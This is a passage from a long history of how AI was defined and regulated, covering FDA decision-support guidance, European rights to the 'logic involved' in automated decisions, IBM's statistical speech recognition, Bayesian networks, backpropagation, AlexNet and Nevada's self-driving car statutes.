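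"Impossible" therefore described one way of checking and was not a ban. In 1995 the FDA had already approved PAPNET, a device that used neural networks to pick out suspicious cells on cervical smears. The guidance was also advisory, and reviewers decided how closely to examine software based on how badly a failure could injure someone, whatever the technique.

Congress later gave reviewable reasons a different role. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software for health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device, which takes it out of the FDA's hands. The software must meet four conditions:

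- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them.

In 1998 the FDA wanted the expert systems it regulated to provide a reviewable line of reasoning. From 2016 providing one was among the conditions for exemption from regulation. The statute names no technique, but a program that prints its rules has an obvious advantage in meeting this condition. Much depends on what counts as a "basis".

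The FDA's current guidance is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version three weeks old. The FDA says makers should explain in plain language how they arrived at the recommendations, and it lists machine learning among the acceptable approaches, beside expert panels and statistical modelling. Makers should also describe the data, so that doctors can tell whether it resembles their own patients, and report the results of studies that tested the software. The program should point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. The FDA thinks it will help doctors to see how the logic applied to the individual patient, but it does not ask for a printout of rules. It now accepts as the basis for a recommendation much the same information it asked network designers for in 1998.

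A reasoning path lets a doctor catch a mistake in the case in front of her, such as a rule that wrongly assumes an infection began in hospital. Test results show her how often the software is right about people like her patient, but not whether it is right this time. MYCIN's explanations gave her a reasoning path but no test results. Test results alone help her decide how far to trust a recommendation, but she can hardly review the basis for it in the ordinary sense of those words. The FDA has stretched the statute somewhat to make room for programs that have no reasoning path to show.

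The FDA has been stricter about time. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the last condition, because a doctor in a hurry can't properly review its reasoning. People also tend to rely too much on automated advice, which is called automation bias, and the FDA warns that urgency makes this worse. Few medical programs since MYCIN have displayed their reasoning so fully, yet its advice on meningitis, which can kill within hours, would probably count as urgent and so remain under FDA regulation.

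The table shows how the four strep programs described at the start would probably fare under the two documents.

| Strep program | 1998 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's rules | Check the rules and show the reasoning path | Probably outside regulation, if it cites the guideline it follows |
| Formula fitted to patients' records | No special heading; a new method might need clinical trials | Probably free of FDA requirements, if the maker describes the data and tests |
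| Network that reads throat photographs | Justify the design and training data, then run more tests | A regulated device, because it analyses a medical image |
| General-purpose model | Justify the class of data it is meant to analyse, which could be almost anything | Depends on whether its maker intends it for medical use, for whom, and with what inputs |

In 2026, a neural network that diagnoses from a photograph is a regulated device because its input is an image, even if it explains its diagnosis very well. The law distinguishes software by the kind of input it takes. This also separated the techniques fairly well when rule-based programs handled typed symptoms and pattern recognisers handled images. A doctor can now type a patient's symptoms into a general-purpose model and attach a photograph in the same message. When a product has several functions, the FDA assesses the regulated function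 on its own, but it is not obvious how to do that for a single model that answers from both inputs at once.

### The logic involved

The oldest of the three rules came from a dispute over government records, not AI. In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a French government plan to link official files on every citizen through one identity number. The scandal led to the law on computing and liberties of 6 January 1978, which gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when somebody relied on the results against them. No court could base an assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile, and no public or private body could base one on such a profile alone.

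The drafters assumed that automated processing contains reasoning that somebody can state. They were not thinking specifically of expert systems such as MYCIN, which had barely left the laboratory in 1978. The assumption held for a program that calculated benefits. It also held for the scorecards that lenders were beginning to use, which might add so many points for a steady job and so many for owning a house. Statisticians had derived those points from past loans, but a person could still read the whole card in a minute. The rule depended on the calculation being short and legible, whether it came from an expert or from data.

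The European Union adopted the idea in its data protection directive of 1995. People could ask for "the logic involved" in automated processing of data about them, at least when a machine alone had made a significant decision about matters such as their work performance or creditworthiness. According to the preamble, this right should not harm trade secrets or software copyright, but companies could not refuse all information on those grounds.

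Companies relied on the warning. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who had been unable to finance a car and wanted to know how SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, had scored her. SCHUFA had to tell her which data about her had gone into the score, but it could keep secret the weight it gave each item and the groups it had compared her with. So in the rule's first decades, when the logic was often simple enough to print, commercial secrecy was a bigger obstacle to seeing it than any technical difficulty.

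The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, strengthened the wording to "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for the person. Lawyers disagreed about what this required. The GDPR's preamble mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached, but a preamble is not binding. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi of Oxford argued in 2017 that people could therefore demand only a general account of how the system worked, not the reasons for their own result. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

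By then deep learning had made the question harder. A network with millions of weights performs a calculation that nobody can state as reasoning. The French Constitutional Council dealt with one version of this problem in June 2018, when it reviewed an amendment to the 1978 law. It held that a public authority must be able to explain to the person concerned, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the processing worked in their case. The authority therefore could not rely solely on an algorithm that might revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The ruling clearly covers a program that keeps learning while in use. It is less clear about a network whose weights its engineers have frozen, and it is doubtful that an official could explain such a network in detail. The old assumption about reasoning did restrict a technique in this case, and the judges seem to have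 intended that.

The EU Court of Justice took a more flexible line. In December 2023, in another case about SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Before that, the agency could say that the bank had made the decision, and the bank could say that it didn't know how the score was calculated. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check had found her credit inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

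It also held that neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Companies can no longer decide this for themselves, as SCHUFA in effect could after 2014.

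On this reading, a full printout of MYCIN's 500 rules might well fail the test, and a neural network might pass it. For example, under Centor's strep formula, a patient with three of the four signs has a 32% chance of infection. She can understand that her chance would have been 15% without a fever, even if she doesn't know the formula. Anyone can find this out by running the program again with one answer changed, which works as well for a network with 28 million weights as for a formula with four.

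But an answer of this kind can be true and still not very helpful. Suppose a lender would have accepted a woman if she had earned a tenth more, or if she had lived in a different street. The lender has an obvious motive for mentioning only her income. The Court's insistence on the principles actually applied should limit such selective answers, although the woman may have no way of spotting them. The method also works best when the inputs are few and have names. Listing the pixels of a photograph that would have had to differ explains little, and a general-purpose model may change its answer when a user merely rewords the question. Above all, a changed result shows how the program behaves near one person's case but gives no reason to think that behaviour is justified. The French law of 1978 had included a right to contest the reasoning as well as to know it.

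### How well reinterpretation has worked

All this can be used to defend the drafters. They chose loose words such as "arrangements", "basis" and "logic", which have stretched to cover programs that nobody had in mind. A list of approved techniques would have been clearer in 1988 but useless by 2018. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* argues that judges have also extended ordinary copyright to highly automated output, which proved the lobbyists of the 1980s wrong and means the special section is needed less and less.

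The best example is *THJ Systems v Sheridan* (2023), about charts that financial software drew. Both sides had relied on section 9(3) in their written claims. The Court of Appeal didn't need it, because the software's developer had made enough free choices, including colours and fonts, to be the human author under ordinary copyright rules. Ong concludes that judges use the section only as a fallback when they can't find a human author.

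The defence works best for the FDA. Its staff knew in 1998 that they were dealing with two techniques and wrote a test for each. Because guidance isn't binding, they can replace it quickly, but this also means that companies and patients can't count on it for long. Legislation moves much more slowly. Thirty years passed between the directive's "logic involved" and a ruling from the EU's highest court on what a refused customer should receive. In the meantime, most people who asked had to accept whatever the company chose to tell them. A court can only reinterpret a rule when somebody brings a case, and few people will sue over a phone contract at €10 a month.

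## 1970–2011: statistical learning under other names

While lawmakers were writing legislation for rule-based programs, engineers were building programs that learned their behaviour from data. Few of these engineers called their work AI. Speech recognition is the clearest example, because two large efforts began within a year of each other and only one was called AI.

### Speech recognition at IBM

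IBM set up a speech recognition group in early 1972 because its managers feared that customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and speech recognition promised to use much more. Frederick Jelinek took over the group that summer after ten years in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. He recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that only four of the group's members knew anything about speech. Jelinek treated the speaker's words as a message and the sound as a garbled copy of it, so the program had to find the message most likely to have produced that copy.

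For a sound A, the program should choose the string of words W with the highest P(W|A), the probability of the words given the sound. By Bayes' theorem, P(W|A) equals P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A). P(A) is the same for every W, so the program can ignore it and choose the W that makes P(A|W) × P(W) largest.

The first factor, P(A|W), is the probability of the sound given the words. The program estimated it with what the group called the acoustic model. It turned each hundredth of a second of sound into one of 200 symbols and represented each word as a chain of states, known as a hidden Markov model. At each step, the chain outputs a symbol and either stays in its current state or moves on, with probabilities that the program estimated from recordings. If somebody speaks slowly, the chain stays in its states for longer.

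The second factor, P(W), is the probability that anyone would say those words, and it comes from the language model. At first the group used a small artificial grammar, which generated sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." When the group moved to real office correspondence in about 1978, it needed a model of ordinary English. A linguist on the team had promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. The group instead assumed that the probability of each word depends only on the two words before it, and estimated that probability by counting three-word sequences, called trigrams, in a large body of text.

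Suppose a patient says "He has a sore throat" and swallows the last sound, so the word could be "throat" or "throw". In an invented text of a million words, "a sore" occurs 50 times and "sore" 100 times.

| | "throat" | "throw" |
|---|---|---|
| Times it follows "a sore" | 30 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Times it follows "sore" | 50 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Times it occurs anywhere | 200 of 1,000,000 | 500 of 1,000,000 |
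| Language model's estimate | 0.51 | 0.00005 |
| Probability of this sound if the speaker said it | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.00051 | 0.0000002 |

On sound alone, "throw" scores four times as high as "throat". The language model scores "throat" so much higher than "throw" that the program writes "throat". The earlier words in the sentence contribute the same factor to both scores, so they don't affect the choice.

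The language model's estimate combines the first three rows with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a method engineers call smoothing. For "throat" this gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.0002, or about 0.51. For "throw" only the last term is above zero. Without smoothing, "a sore throw" would have a probability of exactly zero, and the program could never transcribe it, however clearly someone said it. With smoothing, the program will transcribe it if the sound is more than about 10,000 times as probable for "throw" as for "throat". Most possible trigrams are missing from the training text, because IBM's 5,000-word vocabulary allows 125 billion of them and even 100 million words of text contain fewer than one in a thousand.

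Finding that much text was hard before the web. According to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, the best source was a set of legal documents, about 100 million words, that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust charges. By 1984 the group had a system called Tangora that took dictation with a 5,000-word vocabulary, provided that the speaker paused between words and had first trained it on their own voice. Haigh writes that a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence, but Jelinek remembered delivering nearly immediate results by that year, as he had promised his managers.

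The program had no representation of what a throat is, and many linguists thought a program without such knowledge could not recognize speech. StatsChat (2016) quotes the linguist Geoffrey Pullum, who admitted that in the 1980s he thought recognizing connected speech was harder than working out the grammar and literal meaning of a written sentence, and that nobody would manage the first without the second. Jelinek himself had been "sure" that grammar would improve his models, but when his group added parts of speech to the language model, it did not help.

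### The same method inside and outside AI

In 1971 ARPA (now DARPA) began Speech Understanding Research, a five-year programme funded at $3 million a year. The agency treated it as AI. *Xiaochang Li, Divination Engines* (Green, 2026), a review of Li's history of language processing, quotes Li's description of the work as "carried out under the broad mandate of artificial intelligence research". The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published Newell's *Speech understanding systems* (1973), the final report of the study group that planned the programme. The director of the Stanford Research Institute's Artificial Intelligence Center approved Walker's *Speech Understanding Research* (1973), the annual report on the institute's share of the work.

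*Research in Information Processing*, Newell and Traub's report on ARPA-funded work at Carnegie Mellon University between 1970 and 1973, gave "Artificial Intelligence" and "Speech Understanding" separate headings. They called the headings conventional, so they may have meant little by them, but the separation suggests that even people close to the programme did not always think of speech as part of AI.

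The AI label came from a theory about speech recognition. J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories had argued that matching sounds was not enough and that a computer would need knowledge of language. Green explains that this brought AI into the field, since the computer would have to reason with that knowledge. Most of ARPA's teams therefore wrote rules about word structure, grammar and meaning. IBM had dropped the theory, so it had no comparable reason to call its work AI.

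One of ARPA's own teams also took a statistical approach. James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, built Dragon, which used hidden Markov models, as IBM's system did. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) quotes a journalist's description of it as having "no rule-based expert system, no intelligence. Nothing but numbers." Jelinek thought Dragon clearly the best recogniser in the programme, but he was not neutral, as he had chosen the same method and later hired Baker and his wife Janet. The official test results favoured Harpy, another Carnegie Mellon system. Harpy was Dragon's successor, however, so the statistical approach did well whichever system was better.

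The Bakers moved to IBM, left in 1979, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA gave the company a contract in 1986, when the agency was again funding speech research through Strategic Computing. In 1997 Dragon released a program that took continuous dictation on a home computer with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Over 25 years, the Bakers had used much the same method in an AI programme, in an industrial group outside AI, and in a company with contracts from an AI programme. Classifying their work by its method would therefore have given a different answer about whether it was AI than classifying it by its funder.

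DARPA learned from arguments over how it had tested the first programme's systems, and in the new programme it held annual evaluations on agreed material. The evaluations measured results regardless of method, so a team with no linguistic theory could win, and the other teams could see that it had won. The council reports that successful techniques spread quickly but that critics thought the tests narrowed research. Green adds a sharper criticism from Li's book, that statistical systems had an advantage because they were the easiest kind to test.

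### The rejected translation paper

The label mattered more when the IBM group turned to translation in 1987, although the method was almost identical. To translate a French sentence F, the program looked for the English sentence E that made P(F|E) × P(E) largest, treating the French as a garbled version of an English original. Nobody in the group spoke French when they began, and they trained the program on the records of the Canadian parliament, which existed in both languages.

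IBM researchers sent their first results on statistical translation to Coling, a computational linguistics conference, in 1988. The anonymous reviewer replied that researchers had recognised the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950, that "the crude force of computers is not science", and that the paper was outside the conference's scope. Speech engineers could ignore meaning without much objection because people regarded sound as an engineering problem, but people thought translation was about meaning.

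This is an unusually clear case of a field's boundary keeping out a method that worked, but the exclusion did little damage. The group published a full account in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 1990, Jelinek gave a keynote lecture to the field's main association the same year, and by about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language processing. DARPA helped by bringing speech and language researchers together in joint workshops from 1989 to 1994. The method has since come to be called AI. Li's introduction to the book, excerpted in *Read an Excerpt from “Divination Engines”*, says language processing is broadly defined as an applied branch of AI.

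### Pearl's networks

Probability entered AI itself through researchers who still wanted programs to hold knowledge that people could read. Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s and described them in his 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as whether a patient has strep, and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of states of its direct causes. When new evidence arrives, the program uses the rules of probability to update the probabilities across the network.

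Twenty yes-or-no facts have over a million possible combinations, and a program that assumes nothing about how they are related needs a probability for nearly every one. If no fact has more than two direct causes, the tables hold at most 80 probabilities.

MYCIN's certainty factors could not easily reduce support for one diagnosis when another explained the same symptom. In an invented example, one patient in ten has strep and, independently, one in ten has flu. Either illness always causes fever, and nothing else does. Out of 100 patients, 19 will then have a fever, and 10 of those will have strep, so a fever raises the probability of strep from 10% to 53%. If the patient then tests positive for flu, the flu explains the fever and the probability of strep falls back to 10%. A Bayesian network makes this adjustment automatically. In a program like MYCIN, a rule that took fever as evidence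 of strep would leave that support in place after the flu test, unless somebody had written another rule to remove it.

AI researchers accepted Pearl's networks fairly readily because the networks represented knowledge. A doctor can look at the arrows in a network and dispute one. Jelinek's trigram counts have no such structure, and neither do the weights of a neural network. Pearl has dismissed the systems that later dominated the field as "just fitting a curve to data".

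Government funding for probabilistic methods came a little later. Daphne Koller, then a new professor at Stanford, applied them in a DARPA programme called High Performance Knowledge Base. She recalls, in a contribution to Alspector and Dietterich (2020), *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, that symbolic logic was then the dominant approach, even to learning, and that her project was an outlier. The programme manager funded it anyway, and after it did well DARPA asked for such methods in its next programme. The programme was named for knowledge bases, but this did little harm because the manager was willing to be persuaded. The system served Koller well, however, and applicants who were turned away have left no comparable record.

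### AI as the study of rational agents

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines AI without reference to symbols or people, as the study of agents, which receive information from their surroundings and act on them. An agent amounts to a function from everything it has perceived so far to an action. As a first approximation, a rational agent does whatever will make it most successful. Since it seldom knows what will succeed, it should choose the action with the best expected result, given what it has perceived and what it already knows.

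This definition is by function, and the word "expected" brings probability back in. For example, a doctor may have to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics before the culture is ready. Suppose that treating an infected patient gains 10 points and treating an uninfected one loses 5. If p is the probability of infection, the expected value of treatment is 10p − 5(1 − p), which is positive when p is more than one third. By the 1981 figures for strep, a patient with three signs has a 32% chance of infection and should wait for the test, while a patient with four has a 56% chance and should have the antibiotics at once. That agrees with the usual guidance, though the points are invented, and a doctor who worried more about resistant bacteria would set them differently.

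The definition doesn't specify where p comes from, or whether the program calculates it at all. The program can use an expert's estimate, a fitted formula or a neural network, as long as its actions turn out well. Russell and Norvig listed if-then rules, neural networks and programs based on decision theory as different ways of building the same function. A learning program fits the definition easily, because learning improves the function. Their textbook had a chapter on neural networks, one of 27, whereas Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook had two sentences on them.

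A definition this wide also covers things that hardly anyone would call intelligent. Haigh notes that a thermostat counts as an agent, though only in the lowest of the book's four classes. He also sees the idea as a return to cybernetics, the tradition that McCarthy had chosen the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid.

The definition does not seem to have caused the change. According to Russell, leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps had adopted probabilistic methods within a few years of Pearl's work, either before the textbook appeared or around the same time. The textbook probably had a greater effect on students. It quickly became the standard undergraduate text around the world, so a new generation learned to see probabilistic programs as an ordinary part of AI.

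### Backpropagation

Neural network research revived separately, mostly among people outside the leading AI laboratories. In the 1980s several groups found similar ways to correct the weights leading into the middle layers, a problem that Widrow and others had failed to solve in the 1960s. The psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, published the best-known method in *Nature* in 1986 and called it back-propagating errors.

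The method needs units whose output changes smoothly. A common choice is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the unit's total input. The same curve turns a count of strep symptoms into a probability. The smallest useful example has one input, one hidden unit, one output unit and two weights. Let the input be 1, the first weight 0, the second weight 1 and the correct answer 1.

1. Run the network forwards. The hidden unit receives 1 × 0 = 0 and gives out 0.5. The output unit receives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and gives out 0.622.
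2. Compare the output with the correct answer. It is 0.378 too low.
3. Multiply this gap by the steepness of the output unit's curve at that point, which is 0.622 × (1 − 0.622) = 0.235. The result, 0.089, is the output unit's error signal.
4. Send the signal backwards. Multiply 0.089 by the weight between the two units, which is 1, and by the steepness of the hidden unit's curve, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The hidden unit's error signal is 0.022.
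5. Change each weight by the signal of the unit it leads into, times the number that passed along it. The second weight rises by 0.089 × 0.5 = 0.044 and the first by 0.022 × 1 = 0.022.

When run again, the network outputs 0.629, which is slightly closer to 1. Engineers repeat this over thousands of examples. A hidden unit that feeds several units in the next layer adds up the signals that come back from all of them, and the same steps apply through any number of layers.

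With Rosenblatt's on-off units, the signal at step 3 would be zero. The backward run calculates the correction for every weight at once, using roughly as much computation as a forward run. Changing one weight at a time and measuring the effect would have required more than 36,000 runs per example for ALVINN, the 1989 steering network.

### Reading cheques

Bell Laboratories had been applying such networks to handwritten digits since the mid-1980s, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read postcodes. In 1996 NCR built the technology into its commercial cheque-reading machines. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio helped create the technology.

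LeNet-5, which LeCun's group described in 1998, took a 32-by-32-pixel image and gave ten outputs. Each unit in its first layer was connected to only a 5-by-5 patch of the image. The units formed six 28-by-28 grids, and all the units in a grid shared 25 weights and a threshold, so each grid searched the whole image for one small feature, such as the end of a stroke. The layer had only 156 adjustable numbers for its 4,704 units, compared with 4.8 million if every unit had its own connection to every pixel. A second kind of layer shrank each grid, which made the exact position of a stroke matter less, and later layers combined small features into larger ones.

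Each unit in LeNet-5's early layers depended on only a few points in the image, like the units in Minsky and Papert's theorems, but the later layers of adjustable weights compensated for this limit.

This success did not make neural networks dominant even among people who studied learning programs. Alspector and Dietterich write that other statistical methods, such as decision trees, seemed to have similar properties and better theoretical foundations, and that they led the field from the 1990s until deep learning in the 2010s. Computers were also too slow for networks much larger than LeNet-5. So the label "AI" was not the main thing that held neural networks back in those years, if it held them back at all.

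### Who used the name

The change in the textbooks did not bring the researchers back. According to Haigh's figures, combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply and reached its lowest point in about 1999. It recovered fully in the early 2010s, but people were now spread over about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots, computer vision and neural networks, instead of the two general ones that had once dominated. The conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which began in 1987, was by then much larger than the annual meeting of the American AI association. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested.

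In the 1970s, AI researchers were no longer accepting papers on pattern recognition. By 2011, an AI conference wanted to attract the successors of the pattern recognition researchers, but they had little use for the conference. The two groups never split completely, though. As a student in 1994, Haigh interviewed Manchester University's AI group. Two of its seven members worked on neural networks, and its professor named neural nets as the most recent of the field's three "islands of success". Another member was so attached to logic that he wanted AI to stand for "automated inference".

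The people who built classification systems took a broader view of AI than the conferences did. The 1998 version of the ACM's classification of computing topics, which authors use to label their papers, listed "connectionism and neural nets" under learning in its AI section. It also listed neural nets under pattern recognition and computer architecture, and put speech recognition under AI as a branch of language processing. By 2000, the American patent system had a class for artificial intelligence, with one group of subclasses for neural networks and another for knowledge processing, but speech recognition was in a different class with linguistics and audio.

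In 1999 the National Research Council also counted patents on neural networks and adaptive systems as "AI-related", and found that the number per year had risen from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996. Looser rules on patenting algorithms explain some of that increase. Still, attendance at AI conferences fell over much the same period, so the technology was spreading even as the community that called its work AI shrank.

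In 2012 the ACM revised its classification scheme, making machine learning a separate heading alongside artificial intelligence and placing neural networks under machine learning. Speech recognition stayed under AI. The new headings matched how researchers had divided themselves for two decades, but companies soon began calling neural networks AI again.

### Stigma, brand or moving goalposts

One common explanation is the "AI effect", the tendency to stop calling a problem AI once a computer can solve it. Michie's definition of AI as a name for unsolved problems had made this tendency a rule. The council's observation that AI's commercial successes were "mostly hidden from view" inside larger programs seems to support this explanation. The AI effect also describes fairly well what later happened to expert systems.

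The idea that problems stop being called AI once they are solved fits statistical learning badly, because the timing is wrong. IBM's speech group worked outside what was called AI from the start, twelve years before it had a practical system. Neural networks were no longer called AI by the mid-1970s, when they had few successes to reclassify. A more modest version of the idea fits better. When a program recognised speech by counting words, many people concluded that it was doing something other than understanding, and Coling's reviewer even denied that it was science. They objected to the method, and would have done so whether or not the problem was solved.

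The histories also count failures and successes unevenly. A 2014 copy of the Wikipedia article *AI winter* lists DARPA's frustration with its speech programme in the early 1970s among the field's smaller setbacks. That programme was labelled AI. IBM's parallel work succeeded without the label, so it does not appear among the field's successes.

Stigma after the collapse of the expert systems market is a better explanation for the 1990s. Companies that had sold expert systems renamed the same idea "business logic", and Haigh thinks that lingering embarrassment is one reason people promoted neural networks as machine learning or big data. But stigma cannot explain 1972, when AI was respectable enough for ARPA to use the name for its own speech programme. It only partly explains the neural conference of 1987, since attendance at AI meetings had peaked just the year before. Haigh's second reason,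 that symbolic researchers ran the AI associations and neural network specialists felt more comfortable elsewhere, does cover the conference. The council similarly says that engineers who borrowed from information theory and statistics often did not think of themselves as AI researchers. Jelinek, for example, had trained in information theory, as had his colleague Lalit Bahl, and he called ARPA's teams "the competition".

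Haigh treats AI as a brand, a name that people attach to whatever it will help them sell or fund, so what the name covers changes over time. *History of AI series in CACM* describes a planned book whose focus is "the brand itself". His best evidence comes from IBM, which did not regard Jelinek's statistical work as AI in the 1970s. In 2011 it presented Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as an example of AI, although Watson worked largely by finding phrases that were statistically similar to the clue, a method closer to Jelinek's than to MYCIN's.

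This account risks explaining anything, because any use of the name "AI" can be attributed to marketing afterwards. It can be tested when someone had a visible reason to want or avoid the name. ARPA's speech programme is such a case. Lawrence Roberts, who started it, also gave AI a formal programme and its own budget line at the agency, and these needed projects. IBM's managers in 1972 wanted to sell computing power, and the name would not have helped them do that.

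## 2011–2020: deep learning and the first statutory definitions

In 2011 most people who built neural networks still called their work machine learning. Over the next five years companies and journalists started calling it AI, and legislators began to put the term into law.

### AlexNet

The change began with a contest that the creators of ImageNet, a collection of millions of hand-labelled photographs, ran every year from 2010. Entrants received about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog and types of vehicle, and their programs then had to classify new ones. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong. The best entry of 2011 had an error rate of 25.8%.

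In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. Its error rate was 15.3%. The runner-up's was 26.2%, slightly worse than that of the previous year's winner.

The runner-up's engineers had chosen by hand how to measure the edges and textures in a picture, then trained statistical classifiers on those measurements. AlexNet learned both what to measure and how to classify the results. Its design was close to that of LeNet-5, the 1998 digit-reading network, but it had about 60 million adjustable numbers, a thousand times as many.

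A network of that size was hard to train. In backpropagation the error signal tends to shrink at every hidden layer, because the program multiplies it by the steepness of each unit's curve. The S-shaped curve in the earlier example has a steepness of at most 0.25, so after seven layers of such units at most 0.25⁷ of the signal is left, or about 1/16,000, unless large weights make up for the loss. AlexNet's units instead output zero if their total input was negative and the total itself if it was positive, which made the steepness exactly 1 for every active unit. The team also switched off a random half of the units in two of the later layers at each training step, so that no unit could rely too heavily on particular others. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

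The winning figure came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of photographs. A single network had an error rate of about 18%, which would still have won easily. Other teams soon switched to the same approach, and by 2015 the winning error rate was 3.6%.

The runner-up to AlexNet was also a form of statistical learning, so AlexNet's win was not a win over symbolic AI. The abstract of the Toronto paper doesn't mention AI. The label became attached to this work as companies invested in it. In December 2013 Facebook opened an AI laboratory under Yann LeCun, who had built LeNet-5, and a month later Google bought DeepMind, a London company that hoped to build general intelligence from learning programs. By May 2015 The Economist was writing of an "AI arms race" among Google, Facebook, Amazon and Baidu. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one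 of the world's best players of the board game Go, in four games out of five. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, and an AI researcher of the 1970s might have accepted the search as AI.

This fits Haigh's account of AI as a brand that people attach to whatever it will help sell. But it was also reasonable to call deep learning AI. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal had listed "Neuron Nets" among its topics, and deep learning was now doing things that people had always considered AI, such as recognising objects and playing difficult games.

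Lawyers quickly began to treat machine learning as part of AI. The ACM, the computer scientists' professional body, had listed the two under separate headings in its 2012 subject classification. In 2016 Matthew Scherer, an American attorney, explained machine learning in a law journal by quoting a reference website that called it a type of AI. In January 2021 a US federal statute defined machine learning as "an application of artificial intelligence".

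### Nevada strikes out its definition

Nevada's legislators had to define AI before most of this happened. On 7 April 2011 an Assembly committee heard A.B. 511, a bill that covered parking for electric cars as well as self-driving cars. David Goldwater, who represented Google, presented the self-driving part. The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011) record that he asked members to imagine a car that came when they phoned it, and reassured them that the technology was much like the lane assistance in a Lexus. Members asked about insurance, testing and sending a dog to the groomer by car. Nobody spoke against the bill or asked what it meant by AI.

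The bill became law that June. It defined AI as using computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings", and the Nevada Revised Statutes keep that wording in *Artificial intelligence defined* (2011). The law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses AI, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without the active intervention of a human operator, according to Physics Today's *Self-driving cars get the go-ahead in Nevada* (2011).

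Like Minsky's 1968 definition, this one works by comparison with people, but Minsky had limited his to things that require intelligence. Nevada's drafters dropped that condition, and much of what people do requires no intelligence. A computer-controlled shop-window dummy that waves at passers-by would qualify, as would the electronics that brake a car when the one in front stops, since a driver would do the same. Even Google's car did not fit the definition perfectly. Goldwater had praised the technology for seeing in every direction at once and for removing human error, and one could argue, if pedantically, that a machine that does this isn't mimicking a human driver.

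While the bill was still in committee, Ryan Calo, a lawyer at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, welcomed it in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars* (2011) but called its definition of an autonomous vehicle unclear and even circular. He doubted that the bill was intended to have the state test and certify the self-parking Lexus LS 460L. Goldwater had cited the likeness to a Lexus as a reason not to worry, but Calo saw it as the problem with the definition.

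The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles was the first to narrow the term. Its *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012), in force from 1 March that year, excluded cars with features such as parking assistance, emergency braking or adaptive cruise control unless they could also carry out all the mechanical operations of driving without a person's active control or continuous monitoring.

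Without that exclusion, the car makers would have faced the same regulation's requirements for autonomous vehicles. Before a dealer could sell one, it needed certification that it met safety requirements, such as keeping its sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. Its owner needed special number plates, and its operator needed an endorsement on their driving licence. To test one on the road, a company needed a bond of at least $1 million and proof of 10,000 miles already driven in autonomous mode.

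The car makers still wanted the statute changed, presumably because a department can rewrite its own regulation. In 2013 Alfredo Alonso, representing the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, spoke in support of a new bill, S.B. 313. He told an Assembly committee that the issues had been "primarily with the definition", since many cars already had blind-spot detection and some could park themselves (Nevada Legislature, *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation*, 2013). The Alliance had other aims too, as the bill also protected manufacturers from liability for defects that somebody else caused by converting an ordinary car into a self-driving one.

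S.B. 313, which became law on 2 June 2013, defined "autonomous technology" instead of AI. The term meant technology on a vehicle that can drive it without the active control or monitoring of a human operator. The Nevada Revised Statutes, *Autonomous technology defined* (2014), list excluded features, but the exclusion does not apply if any of them, "alone or in combination", lets the car drive without a person in control. Without that proviso, a self-driving car made entirely from excluded features could have fallen outside the definition.

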